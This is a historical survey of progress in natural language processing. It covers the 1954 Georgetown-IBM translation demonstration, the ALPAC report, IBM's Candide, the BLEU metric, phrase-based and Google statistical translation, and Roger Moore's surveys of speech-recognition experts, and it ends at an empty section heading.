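# Progress in natural language processing since the 1990s, and whether the field was fairly judged to lag behind expectations

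## What the field was expected to do, and why it was called a disappointment by 1990

Natural language processing (NLP) is computing that takes human language as input or produces it. It includes machine translation, speech recognition, question answering, summarizing and conversation. Serious work began in the early 1950s, and for most of the next sixty years outsiders, funders and many researchers called progress slow. After 2018, and especially after 2022, the field moved faster than most forecasters expected.

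Whether progress had really been slow depends on the standard, and people have used four. The simplest is whether machines could do what named people had predicted by the year they gave. The second is the measured rate of improvement, which requires giving the same test to successive systems. The third is usefulness, meaning whether anyone outside the laboratory relies on a system or pays for it. The fourth and hardest is human-like understanding, where people disagree even about what would count as evidence. A field can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a program that understands nothing can give a chemist the gist of a Russian paper, and a field can improve every year but miss every forecast date.

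### The demonstration of 1954

Alan Turing made a forecast about machine conversation in 1950, but the first forecasts to attract funding were about translation from Russian. On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations within seconds. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert had founded the language institute. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), credited the translations to an electronic "brain."

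The system was very small, with 250 dictionary items (counting word stems and endings separately), six rules, and a little over sixty sentences to translate, most of them about organic chemistry. It was rule-based, meaning that people had written all its knowledge of language by hand, as dictionaries and rules. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces the program through a sentence that begins with the Russian for "magnitude of angle." Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The program found the first Russian word whole, with a single equivalent, and copied out "magnitude." It split the second word into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem had two equivalents, "coal" and "angle," and a code that sent the program to check the entry after it. That entry held the code 222, which meant "take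 the second equivalent," so the program chose "angle." A separate rule for the ending put "of" in front unless the preceding word carried a certain code. The program did not represent nouns, verbs or clauses anywhere.

Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three" years, machine translation in important areas of several languages might well be an accomplished fact, Kenny (1954) reported in the *Christian Science Monitor*. According to Ubell (1954) in the *New York Herald Tribune*, Dostert said machines that could read Russian text without punched cards were possibly three to five years away, and he compared the current state of the work to "Kitty Hawk," where the Wright brothers first flew.

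The forecast was hedged, so quoting only the number is a little unfair. But the experiment gave almost no grounds for any number. By Hutchins's account, a bigger dictionary could have extended the chemistry part only as long as new sentences kept to the same few patterns. The twenty or so sentences on general topics, which the journalists liked best, came out well because the team had written entries and codes specifically for the demonstration. The sample contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences. After CIA money arrived through the National Science Foundation in June 1956, the Georgetown group examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

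### ALPAC

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding machine translation projects for about a decade, and they wanted advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Much of ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), consists of measurements that were careful for their time, although people remember it as a verdict.

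John B. Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, tested six English translations of passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, three by human translators and three by machine. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who could read scientific Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (ordinary clear prose). Nobody rated two versions of the same sentence. The undergraduates' ratings averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. In a separate reading test that ALPAC cites, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

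Human editors could correct the output, but editing eliminated the savings. ALPAC estimated that edited machine translation of 11 million Russian words cost about $400,000, compared with $240,000 through a government service that sent the work to part-time translators. It also found no shortage of translators, since about 500 had registered with the US Employment Service in Washington as looking for work.

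ALPAC's recommendations were milder than their reputation. The committee first asked for support of computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science whose worth did not depend on any practical translation machine. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for it. The committee next asked for faster and cheaper translation, done mostly by people with mechanical aids such as automatic glossaries. It saw no case for spending money in the hope of a working translation machine, of which it found "no immediate or predictable prospect." Victor Yngve of MIT, one of its witnesses, still expected fully automatic translation some day, but thought it would have to wait until the machine could "understand" the text (the quotation marks are his).

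ALPAC's main evidence about the rate of progress was an unfair comparison. The committee printed translations of a Russian article about space biology by four systems of the time, followed by some of the 1954 sentences, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. A reader would conclude that machine translation had become worse in ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, rightly objects that the 1954 program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems were given a text they had not been prepared for. Carroll's ratings are good evidence of how intelligible machine output was in the mid-1960s, but he had no earlier ratings to compare them with.

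The report's effect on funding was also less simple than the usual account suggests. Hutchins says it ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the subject almost shameful. But he adds that projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had stopped before ALPAC reported, and that one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in a news report for *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. ALPAC's figure of $20 million in government spending was probably too high; Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million went to American translation research.

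Nelson also found evidence on both sides of the larger question. R. Ross Macdonald, by then the director of the Georgetown project, told him that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years, about the same interval Dostert had given thirteen years earlier. But at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had been using unedited machine translations regularly for two years and were satisfied with them apart from the grammar. The service cost no less than human translators but was much quicker. ALPAC had also looked at speed, quality and cost, but the machine system it examined for this was the Air Force's, whose output was edited. Hutchins reports that documents took 109 days to come through that system, mostly because of the editing and production.

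### An insider's complaint in 1987

In the 1970s many researchers turned from translation to programs that represented meaning and some knowledge of the world. The best known were Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which took typed instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks, and LUNAR, which answered questions about a geological database. Their success encouraged work on database interfaces, which turn an English question into a query the database can run. This looked like the easiest serious task in the field, since the contents of the database limit what anyone can sensibly ask. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge researcher who took part in much of the field's history, recalls in *Natural Language Processing* (1994) that the task turned out to be far harder than it seemed. Each new database needed its own vocabulary and its own model of the subject, and users wrote ill-formed sentences and left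 their purposes unstated.

In a 1987 workshop paper, *The Rate of Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Norman Sondheimer of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute wrote that the rate of progress had been disappointing "to many, including myself," and that researchers as well as the press had held overblown expectations. His evidence was commercial: he knew of no company that had grown rich on language interfaces, and he judged that the best database interface had come out in the late 1970s and still had no clear rival. (He did not name it, but INTELLECT, which Sparck Jones calls the first significant commercial one, is a reasonable guess.) The prototypes he had heard about were mostly limited and late. New ideas kept coming, but he saw no special reason to think they would scale up any better than the old ones when faced with ambiguous words, faulty input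 and the size of a realistic knowledge base.

He offered several explanations. Researchers, including himself, still underestimated how hard language is. They also followed their leaders from one approach to the next like a school of fish, because the first few years of any new approach supply plenty of easy problems. As a result, they rarely developed the old technology in enough detail to learn what it was worth. He proposed that they stop and build a single system from the best parser, semantic interpreter, generator and other components, then pick one subject and work on the system until it handled as much language as it could. If the field did not do something like this, he expected the funding to dry up.

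This is one man's impression and includes no scores. Sparck Jones describes the same decade more generously, pointing to gains in parsing, translation systems in daily use, and commercial interfaces that people bought. But she also concludes, after forty years of the field, that progress had been "far less than was then expected or at least hoped for." The two well-placed insiders agree that the field fell short of its forecasts, and differ mainly in tone about how useful its work was.

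Sondheimer's diagnosis has held up only in part. One of his two examples of fashion was connectionism, the neural-network research of the 1980s, whose descendants now dominate the field. His complaint about fashion did not help anyone predict which fashions would last. He was more accurate when he remarked, almost in passing, that the field probably could not hope to identify progress unambiguously. That was a fair description in 1987, but it was out of date within a few years.

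### The statistical turn

Sondheimer had asked his colleagues to finish what they had built by hand. Most of them turned instead to statistical methods, which estimate probabilities from large collections of text rather than relying on rules that people write. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the 1990 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, were statistical, but that nearly all of them were ten years later.

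Church and Liberman, who were among the rebels, say the field had been "banging its head on big hard challenges." Text in electronic form was becoming available as never before, and they argued for doing something simple with it. A typical task was part-of-speech tagging, or labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Tait and Wilks (2019), in *Then and now*, describe the same shift from the mid-1990s on, away from parsing whole sentences and toward counting short runs of words. Christopher Manning, in his Stanford course slides, *History of Natural Language Processing*, lists "lowered expectations" among the features of the period, when researchers gave up on full understanding for the time being and worked on parts of the problem.

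It is harder to judge whether the field lagged after 1990, because researchers had changed their goal, for good reasons, while many outsiders still judged them by the old one. A program that tags nearly every word correctly is real progress by the measured rate of improvement, but it has almost no bearing on what Dostert promised.

Manning dates the hand-built period from 1970 to 1992, the statistical one from 1993 to 2012, and the neural one from 2013. But the periods overlap. IBM's speech group was already using statistics in the 1970s and later applied them to translation in a system called Candide. A neural network also learns from data. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts very many internal weights to improve its output. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained at very large scale to predict text and then adapted to many tasks.

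### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next one. The probability of a three-word sequence is a product:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

The bar means "given." The last factor is hard to estimate, and the problem gets worse as sentences grow. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion possible runs of three, and no collection of text contains more than a small fraction of them. Before neural networks, most models therefore used only the last few words to predict the next one. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A model built on runs of two replaces P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) with P(w₃ | w₂), which can be estimated by counting how often w₃ follows w₂ in the text and dividing by the number of times w₂ occurs.

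Manning gives the example of a typing error in "a stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour." The writer may have meant "actress" or "across." The model gives "actress" a probability of 0.0019 after "versatile," and "across" 0.000092. It gives "whose" a probability of 0.0043 after "actress" and 0.000026 after "across." Multiplying each pair makes the reading with "actress" about 3,400 times as probable. The program can choose the right word from counts of adjacent words, without a definition of "actress."

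Language modeling is an old idea. Andrei Markov counted transitions between vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913, Claude Shannon explored n-grams of letters and words in 1948, and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM named the modern language model in 1975. For a long time, language models were components that helped speech recognizers choose between candidates that sound alike. Manning notes that people did not consider them a route to artificial intelligence, which they thought required models of memory, stores of knowledge, planning and abstract reasoning.

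### Scoring everyone on the same data

The other change of these years addressed Sondheimer's worry about identifying progress. American research agencies, above all the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), began to run shared evaluations. The organizers choose a task and have people mark the correct answers in a body of text. They release one part, with the answers, for teams to develop and train their systems on, and hold back the rest. On a set date, every team runs its system on the unseen part, and the organizers score all the output by the same rule. In the Message Understanding Conferences, a system had to read reports and fill in a form for each event, recording what happened, who took part, where and when. Shared evaluations keep teams from picking their own test sentences, as the builders did for the 1954 demonstration.

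A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers can reuse over the years to compare systems. Manning traces the idea for language to Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield tests of document search, which ran from 1957 to 1967 and supplied a collection of documents, a list of queries and the right answers. A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark under stated conditions. These conditions can affect the score. Of Carroll's three human translations, the best averaged 8.30, while the weakest, which was done quickly, averaged 7.36. A claim of human parity, meaning that a system scores no worse than people on a given test, would have been much easier to make against the weakest translation.

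Benchmarks also become less useful when systems score near the maximum, a condition called saturation. If ten systems all score between 97 and 99 percent on a test whose answer key is wrong on 2 percent of the items, their ranking means very little, and the scores cannot show further progress. Saturation was a distant worry for the early shared evaluations because the systems had plenty of room to improve.

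Sparck Jones thought the field had gained enormously from the evaluations, but in 1994 she was already uneasy that they were becoming a new orthodoxy, in which teams might tune their systems to one task and learn little from it. Church and Liberman add that organizers often draw the training and test text from the same population, so the scores are higher than those a sponsor sees once real users try the system.

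## Statistical machine translation, from IBM's Candide to Google Translate

Translation had embarrassed the field more publicly than any other task. It was also where statistical methods won over the most people, though that took more than fifteen years. IBM's researchers began work on Candide, a system that translated French into English, around 1989. In *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (1994), Berger, Brown and colleagues wrote that their goal was fully automatic, high-quality translation and that they were still far from it.

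### How Candide translated a sentence

Candide's designers treated each French sentence as if it had started out in English and then passed through a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line, that turned English into French. The program had to recover the most probable English original. If f is the French sentence and e is a possible English one, Bayes' theorem gives

P(e | f) = P(f | e) × P(e) / P(f)

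P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and look for the e with the largest value of P(f | e) × P(e). A translation model estimates P(f | e), which is how likely the French is if the English was e. A language model estimates P(e), which is how likely e is to appear in English.

It seems roundabout to work out the probability of the French, which is already on the page. The advantage is that neither model has to be very good alone. Take *J'ai faim*, which is word for word "I have hunger," and suppose that the two models give these invented probabilities:

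| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 |
| I am hungry | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |

The translation model scores the literal version four times as high as "I am hungry," because *ai* normally corresponds to "have." The language model scores "I am hungry" a hundred times as high as the literal version, so the product of the two scores is 25 times as high for "I am hungry." The language model would not be enough by itself, since it might well give "I am happy" a higher probability than either.

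Candide usually used a trigram language model, built on sequences of three words. The training text contained 75,349,888 different trigrams, and 71 percent of them occurred exactly once. With trigram counts alone, any sentence containing a trigram missing from the training text would have had a probability of zero, so IBM combined the trigram estimates with estimates from word pairs and single words, which gave missing trigrams a low probability instead.

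The translation model was harder to build. It was trained on 2,205,733 pairs of English and French sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, and nobody had marked which words corresponded. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then made repeated passes through the pairs. On each pass, it used its current probabilities to estimate which words in each pair went together, added up these estimates over all the pairs, and computed new probabilities from the totals. If *devoirs* often appears in sentences paired with ones that contain "homework," and seldom elsewhere, its probability as a translation of "homework" rises with each pass. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization.

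IBM trained five models this way, starting each from the previous one's final numbers. The first had only word translations. Later ones added probabilities for where in the sentence a word would move, and for how many French words an English word produces, since "not" usually becomes *ne ... pas*. The whole computation took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen workstations.

No computer can score every possible English sentence, so Candide built its translations from left to right, kept the most promising beginnings, and then tried small changes to the 140 best results. This shortcut caused only 5 percent of the errors. The rest occurred because the models did not give the highest score to the translation a competent person would have written.

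Candide used some hand-written rules. Before translating, it replaced names and numbers with markers, handled them by rule, and reduced French verbs to infinitives with a tense marker. IBM's programmers also wrote steps that rearranged English to resemble French, so that "my aunt's pen" came closer to *le stylo de ma tante*.

### The ARPA evaluations

DARPA, called ARPA for part of the 1990s, sponsored Candide and two other translation projects and tested them alongside systems already in use. In the first round, in July 1992, panels of professional translators graded the output, taking an average of 26 minutes per passage. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* describes a cheaper method that White, O'Connell and Carlson then tried on the same output and that became the standard.

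The judges only had to know English. To assess adequacy, they read a human translation cut into fragments, mostly shorter than a sentence, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine's version. To assess fluency, they read the machine's version alone, sentence by sentence, and judged how well it read as English. A sentence could therefore get full marks for fluency even if it was a completely wrong translation. The organizers converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 1.

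Berger and colleagues give the scores for French. The comparison system, Systran, was a commercial rule-based program that some people considered the best in the world.

| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Translator using Candide's output | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

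Translators working without a machine scored about 0.83 to 0.84, a weak human baseline because the evaluation used novices rather than professionals. In 1993, translators with Candide's draft and an electronic dictionary on the screen took 62.5 percent as long as they did without them, a better result for editing than ALPAC found in the 1960s. But White, O'Connell and O'Mara later dropped the assisted tests because the times depended too much on the translator's skill and the quality of the screen tools (*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*).

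Candide's English read better than Systran's, but Systran conveyed more of the meaning. This is roughly what one would expect, because Candide's language model made fluent output more likely whether or not it preserved the meaning, and its translation model had been trained on parliamentary debates, while the test passages were about company mergers. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1993) describes a tool for glossing French email that used training text from the same debates. It glossed *nom* ("name") as "behalf" and *société* ("company") as "society," because those senses were the common ones in Parliament. The second error could badly distort an article about mergers, where *société* appears often.

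The gap in adequacy between the two systems narrowed from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year, while both gained about equally in fluency. In IBM's own test on 100 short sentences from the parliamentary record, the number of correct translations rose from 45 to 62.

The statistical approach fared less well in the next round, in January 1994. This round included more commercial systems, and half of the passages were now general news. XLT, a rule-based program from the company Socatra, beat Candide on all three measures: 0.554 against 0.524 for fluency, 0.786 against 0.638 for adequacy, and 0.851 against 0.781 for comprehension, which was a multiple-choice test on the content of each passage. XLT's lead in fluency was only about the size of the typical variation in the results, but its lead in adequacy was larger. Systran came last among the French systems on comprehension.

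In 1993 Candide was more fluent than one rule-based system, but a year later it had no lead over the best one. The Spanish results suggest that years of use and repair mattered more than the choice between statistics and rules. SPANAM, which the Pan American Health Organization used every day, scored highest on every measure, while Pangloss, a university project built on detailed linguistic knowledge, scored lowest on all of them, although its builders had designed it to work with a human helper. Systran had grown out of one of the four programs that ALPAC examined in the 1960s. Candide was promising because it was already competitive with commercial products after about five years, but the results up to 1994 did not show that statistical translation was better than rule-based translation.

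### BLEU, an automatic score

The January 1994 evaluation needed thirty people, who each made an average of 769 judgments in a day. Researchers who change a program daily cannot repeat such an evaluation after each change. In 2001 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a score that a computer could calculate in seconds. It measures how many of the words and short sequences of words in a machine's translation also occur in one or more human reference translations of the same text.

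For each length n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match a reference. A repeated word cannot earn unlimited credit, because the program caps the number of matches. The usual formula then takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, keeps a system from scoring well by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. If the output has c words and the reference closest in length has r, the penalty is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An output of 12 words against a reference of 18 loses about 39 percent of its score. In practice, researchers add up the matches and lengths over a whole test set before applying the formula.

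Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, take an example from a 2005 evaluation. The machine's translation is "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." With punctuation marks counted as words, 15 of its 18 words (0.83) match one of four reference translations, as do 10 of its 17 word pairs (0.59), 5 of its 16 three-word sequences (0.31) and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences (0.20). One reference is also 18 words long, so there is no penalty for being short, and the Bleu score is the geometric mean of the four shares, 0.42.

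The example also shows that BLEU can miss scrambled word order. Only ten of the adjacent word pairs match a reference. One could cut the sentence wherever a pair doesn't match and rearrange the pieces in at least 40,320 ways without lowering the score, though nearly all the results would be gibberish. BLEU also gives no credit for a synonym unless a reference contains it, and it gives every word the same weight, so leaving out "not" lowers the score no more than leaving out "the."

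Despite these flaws, BLEU scores often matched human judgments in practice. But in the 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-generated phrases and edited the result, without translating from the Arabic themselves. BLEU accounted for 14 percent of the variation in adequacy among all seven entries, but for 87 percent without that entry. Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested Systran against two statistical systems that they had trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. They chose one of these to have a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges scored 300 sentences from each system and rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score implied.

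BLEU is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a statistical system is better than another of the same kind, or than its own earlier version, but a poor guide to whether statistical systems are better than rule-based ones, because it favors systems that choose words by n-gram counts. The steady gains that researchers reported in the 2000s were probably real, but anyone who used the same scores to show that the rule-based tradition had failed was relying on a biased test. Researchers knew this but went on using BLEU. Padó, Galley and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating MT output with entailment technology*, wrote that BLEU and similar measures had "increasingly come under suspicion," but that human evaluation was slow, expensive and hard to do reliably.

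### From words to phrases

Candide's translation model worked mainly one word at a time, but some phrases can't be translated that way. The German *es gibt*, for example, literally means "it gives" but is used to mean "there is." In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) compared several ways of translating short runs of words as units, and their simplest method did about as well as any.

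They began with word correspondences of the kind IBM's models produced. From these the program collected every pair of phrases, one in each language, whose words corresponded only to each other. It then counted how often each phrase was paired with each translation. If *es gibt* lined up with "there is" in 70 of 100 cases, that translation got a probability of 0.7. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up the English for each, and tried different orders, penalizing those that moved a phrase a long way. A trigram language model scored the resulting English, as in Candide.

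On French to English, the word-based system scored 0.279 on BLEU and the phrase-based one 0.329. Adding a check on how well the individual words in each phrase translate one another raised the phrase-based score to 0.339. The phrase-based method also scored higher on the other five language pairs, though on Chinese to English the increase was only from 0.119 to 0.142. BLEU is suitable for this comparison because the systems were similar in design and were tested on the same sentences.

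A "phrase" here is any run of words, even one like "house the" that a linguist would not count as a unit of English. When Koehn and colleagues kept only the phrases that a grammarian would accept, they lost more than 80 percent of the phrase pairs and the translations got worse. Keeping all the pairs and giving extra weight to the grammatical ones did not help noticeably. A translator needs "there is" and *es gibt*, though neither is a grammatical unit. Phrases longer than three words added little. The experiment with grammar shows only that this way of adding it removed more information than it supplied, not that grammar is useless for translation. Still, it gave no encouragement to people who had expected progress to come from deeper analysis of sentences.

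### A trillion words

The language model needs only English, and English text was accumulating on the web much faster than translations. Google had both the text and the computers to count it. In August 2006, Franz and Brants (2006) announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that the company would give away, on six DVDs, counts of every sequence of up to five words that occurred at least 40 times in 1,024,908,267,229 words of web pages. "Serve as the initial" occurred 5,331 times and "serve as the injector" 56 times. The list had 977 million different three-word sequences, 13 times as many as Candide's training text, even though most of Candide's occurred only once and would have missed the cutoff.

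A year later Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, described training on up to two trillion words. Their models were tables of n-gram counts, not neural networks like today's large language models. They smoothed the counts with a method they named Stupid Backoff. If a long run of words is missing from the table, the program looks up a shorter run and multiplies its score by a fixed factor. The resulting scores are not proper probabilities, but the method needs little enough computation to use on a table with 300 billion entries.

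Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, reported that translation improved by a nearly constant amount each time the training text doubled, even at two trillion words. Going from one trillion words to two helped about as much as going from one billion to two. But each doubling needed as much new text as all the earlier ones together, and few universities could obtain that much. Researchers elsewhere still accepted the finding, and Schwenk (2008) wrote that Google's entries in the NIST evaluations had "powerfully demonstrated" the effect of doubling the size of the language model. Experiments by Buck (2014) found that very large n-gram models still added 0.5 to 1.4 points of BLEU, on a scale of 100.

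### Google Translate

Google had offered translation since 2001, using a commercial system for eight languages. Franz Och, who had worked on DARPA's translation projects before joining Google, recalls in the company's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the quality was not very good and hardly improved for several years. He was skeptical when Google's engineers told him that learning from data might work at its scale.

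His team collected human translations from all over the web, and Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) adds that the books Google was scanning for its library project contained many good ones. The team entered the 2005 NIST evaluation and did well. Och's *The machines do the translating* (2005) attributes this partly to how easily Google could experiment on huge data sets. But the system took 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences. A year later it took less than a second per sentence and translated better.

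Google launched the statistical service in early 2006, first for Chinese and then for Arabic. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006), the announcement, said that the service worked better on news than on novels and advised people not to try poetry. This was a far more careful promise than Dostert's in 1954. By April 2012 the service covered 64 languages and had more than 200 million users a month. Och estimated that it translated as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. By April 2016 it covered 103 languages and had more than 500 million users, who translated over 100 billion words a day, according to *Ten years of Google Translate* (Turovsky, 2016).

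These are the company's own figures, and a count of words doesn't measure how good the translations were. But they are hard to dismiss as evidence of usefulness. Google gave its translations away, so Sondheimer's commercial test hardly applies, but hundreds of millions of people kept using them.

Church and Hovy had described these customers in a paper they wrote in 1991. They thought the field had been selling to the wrong people. Professional translators hated correcting machine output, and when the Canadian government tried out one commercial system, none of the translators wanted to keep using it. In one text from the trial, a long list of crop varieties, the program had put a French article before every name, and the translator had to delete them all. A reader who only wanted to know what was on the list could have ignored the articles.

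Church and Hovy cited a 1972–73 survey of scientists who read raw output from the Georgetown system at Oak Ridge and at a European research center in Ispra, Italy. The scientists judged 21 percent of the text unintelligible and said it took them almost twice as long to read as an English original. Even so, 96 percent had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87 percent preferred it to a human translation that took three times as long to arrive. Church and Hovy concluded that the field should offer quick, poor translations to readers who were free to refuse them, and free web translation later did almost exactly this. Demand for such translation had existed since the 1960s, but the web services made it free, covered more languages, and were available to anyone with a browser.

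### What people thought of it, and what still went wrong

Researchers changed their minds before the public did. Shen (2005) wrote, before Google's launch, that statistical methods now produced high-quality translations that could be used in real applications "with increasing confidence." Lopez (2007), in *A Survey of Statistical Machine Translation*, saw "tremendous strides in less than two decades." Both worked in the field and had reason to be optimistic, but their tone is very different from Sondheimer's. The shared evaluations seem to have persuaded them more than the website did.

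The website mattered more to journalists, because they used it. A writer for The Next Web (2012) translated tweets from Hebrew within seconds and said this "unlocked a whole world of communication for me." That December, DW's *Online translation* (2012) called the free translators "a godsend." It also repeated Och's claim that his service did most of the translation on the planet, so some of this enthusiasm came from Google's blog.

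Professional translators were more guarded. In the comments under *Google Translate draws 200 million users each month* (2012), on a website for translators, one called the service "a handy tool for basic comprehension and communication" and wondered how many of those users had got what they needed. Another complained that English to Polish had become much worse. A third welcomed the news, reasoning that people who communicate more across languages will hire more translators for important matters. These few comments may not represent translators generally, but the first is close to what the Oak Ridge scientists had thought. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum was harsher, dismissing Google's output in 2013 as "pseudotranslation."

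In 2012 Och told DW that a machine translation was still less pleasant to read than a human one, and he wrote on Google's blog that nothing beat a human translator for nuanced or critical work. Volunteers were still helping to correct the output in 2016. Turovsky counted 90 million contributions from 3.5 million people by April of that year.

The worst errors resulted from the method. In the 2005 Arabic evaluation, the system that BLEU ranked second produced a sentence beginning "Iran has already stated that Kharazi's statements to the conference because of," which then moves on to the king of Jordan and never supplies the missing verb. A human translator had written that Kharazi, the Iranian foreign minister, would boycott the conference. Most of the short runs of words in the machine's version are good English. A language model that uses only the previous two words, or even four, cannot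 detect that a clause has lost its verb, because the subject is already out of range. The faulty sentence matched about as many n-grams in the references as a competing translation that the judges rated nearly perfect.

Word order and word endings caused trouble for similar reasons. Och had pointed out at the launch that Arabic requires moving words over long distances, which phrase tables handle badly, and that it has many forms of each word. IBM had met a mild version of the second problem in French, and its programmers reduced verbs to their infinitives so that Candide would not have to learn *parle* and *parlent* separately. When a word has more forms, the same amount of text contains fewer examples of each, so the problem is worse for languages that have many endings and little text on the web. More data made such errors rarer but did not remove their cause. Google was still translating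 with phrases in 2015 and began to replace them with neural networks in 2016.

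## Speech recognition and 24 years of experts' forecasts

Candide's noisy channel came from speech recognition, where the program recovers words from sound instead of English from French. The language model does the same job in both. A recognizer has an acoustic model in place of the translation model. From the 1980s, this was nearly always a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of short stages, each of which tends to produce certain sounds, and estimates how likely the chain is to have produced the recording.

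Speech researchers also left a much better record of their expectations than machine translation researchers did. Dostert and Macdonald each gave only their own view, whereas attendees at the leading workshop on speech recognition estimated when the same twelve predictions would come true five times between 1997 and 2021.

### The five surveys

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, ran the first survey in December 1997 at a workshop of the engineering society IEEE in Santa Barbara. That April, Dragon Systems had released the first commercial program that could take dictation without a pause after every word, and IBM had followed with its own in June. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes the survey form, which listed twelve statements about the future. People wrote the year in which they thought each would become true, or an X for "never."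 Of 180 attendees, 81 returned the form.

Moore presented the results before the workshop ended. They were so gloomy that the participants, worried about how funding agencies would react, agreed not to publish them. Moore finally published them in 2005, along with the results of a second survey. Until then, most of the forecasts the public heard came from people who sold software.

Moore repeated the survey in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021, adding new statements until there were thirty. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give these results for the original twelve:

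| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median date | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Share answering "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

From 1997 to 2009, the median date in the experts' forecasts moved eighteen years further into the future. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that his colleagues thought progress was slow and the future generally no nearer than before. They had some reason for gloom in 2003, when the Belgian speech company Lernout & Hauspie had gone bankrupt amid a fraud scandal and shares in Nuance, an American speech company, had fallen from a peak of $160 to under $4. According to Moore's timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, the mood at a conference in Geneva that September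 was that the current methods were nearing their limits and the companies were running out of money.

One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years," adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. The respondent was joking, but in both of the early surveys the most common dates were about ten years ahead. In 2009 Moore found no correlation between how optimistic people were and how long they had worked in the field.

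The dates given in the 2021 survey hardly support the dramatic increase in optimism that Moore and Marxer see in its results. The median was five years later than in 2015, which put it only one year closer to the date of the survey. Almost nobody answered "never" any more, but the sample was too small to make much of that. The workshop was online because of the pandemic, and only 21 people replied. If each of them answered all twelve statements, the 2 percent who said "never" comes from six answers. Anyone bored or discouraged by the subject could also have ignored the form.

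The fall in "never" between 2009 and 2015 is better evidence, though the 61 people who answered in 2015 may not have resembled the 127 who answered in 2009. Two of the twelve statements also distort the totals. One was that speech research would no longer be needed, and the other was that people would miss work because they were hoarse from talking to computers. Most respondents up to 2015 sensibly said that neither would ever happen. Without these two statements, the average share answering "never" still rises and then falls, from about 8 percent in 1997 to 13 percent in 2003 and 17 percent in 2009, then to 8 percent in 2015 and under 1 percent in 2021.

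### Matching a transcriber, and fooling a caller

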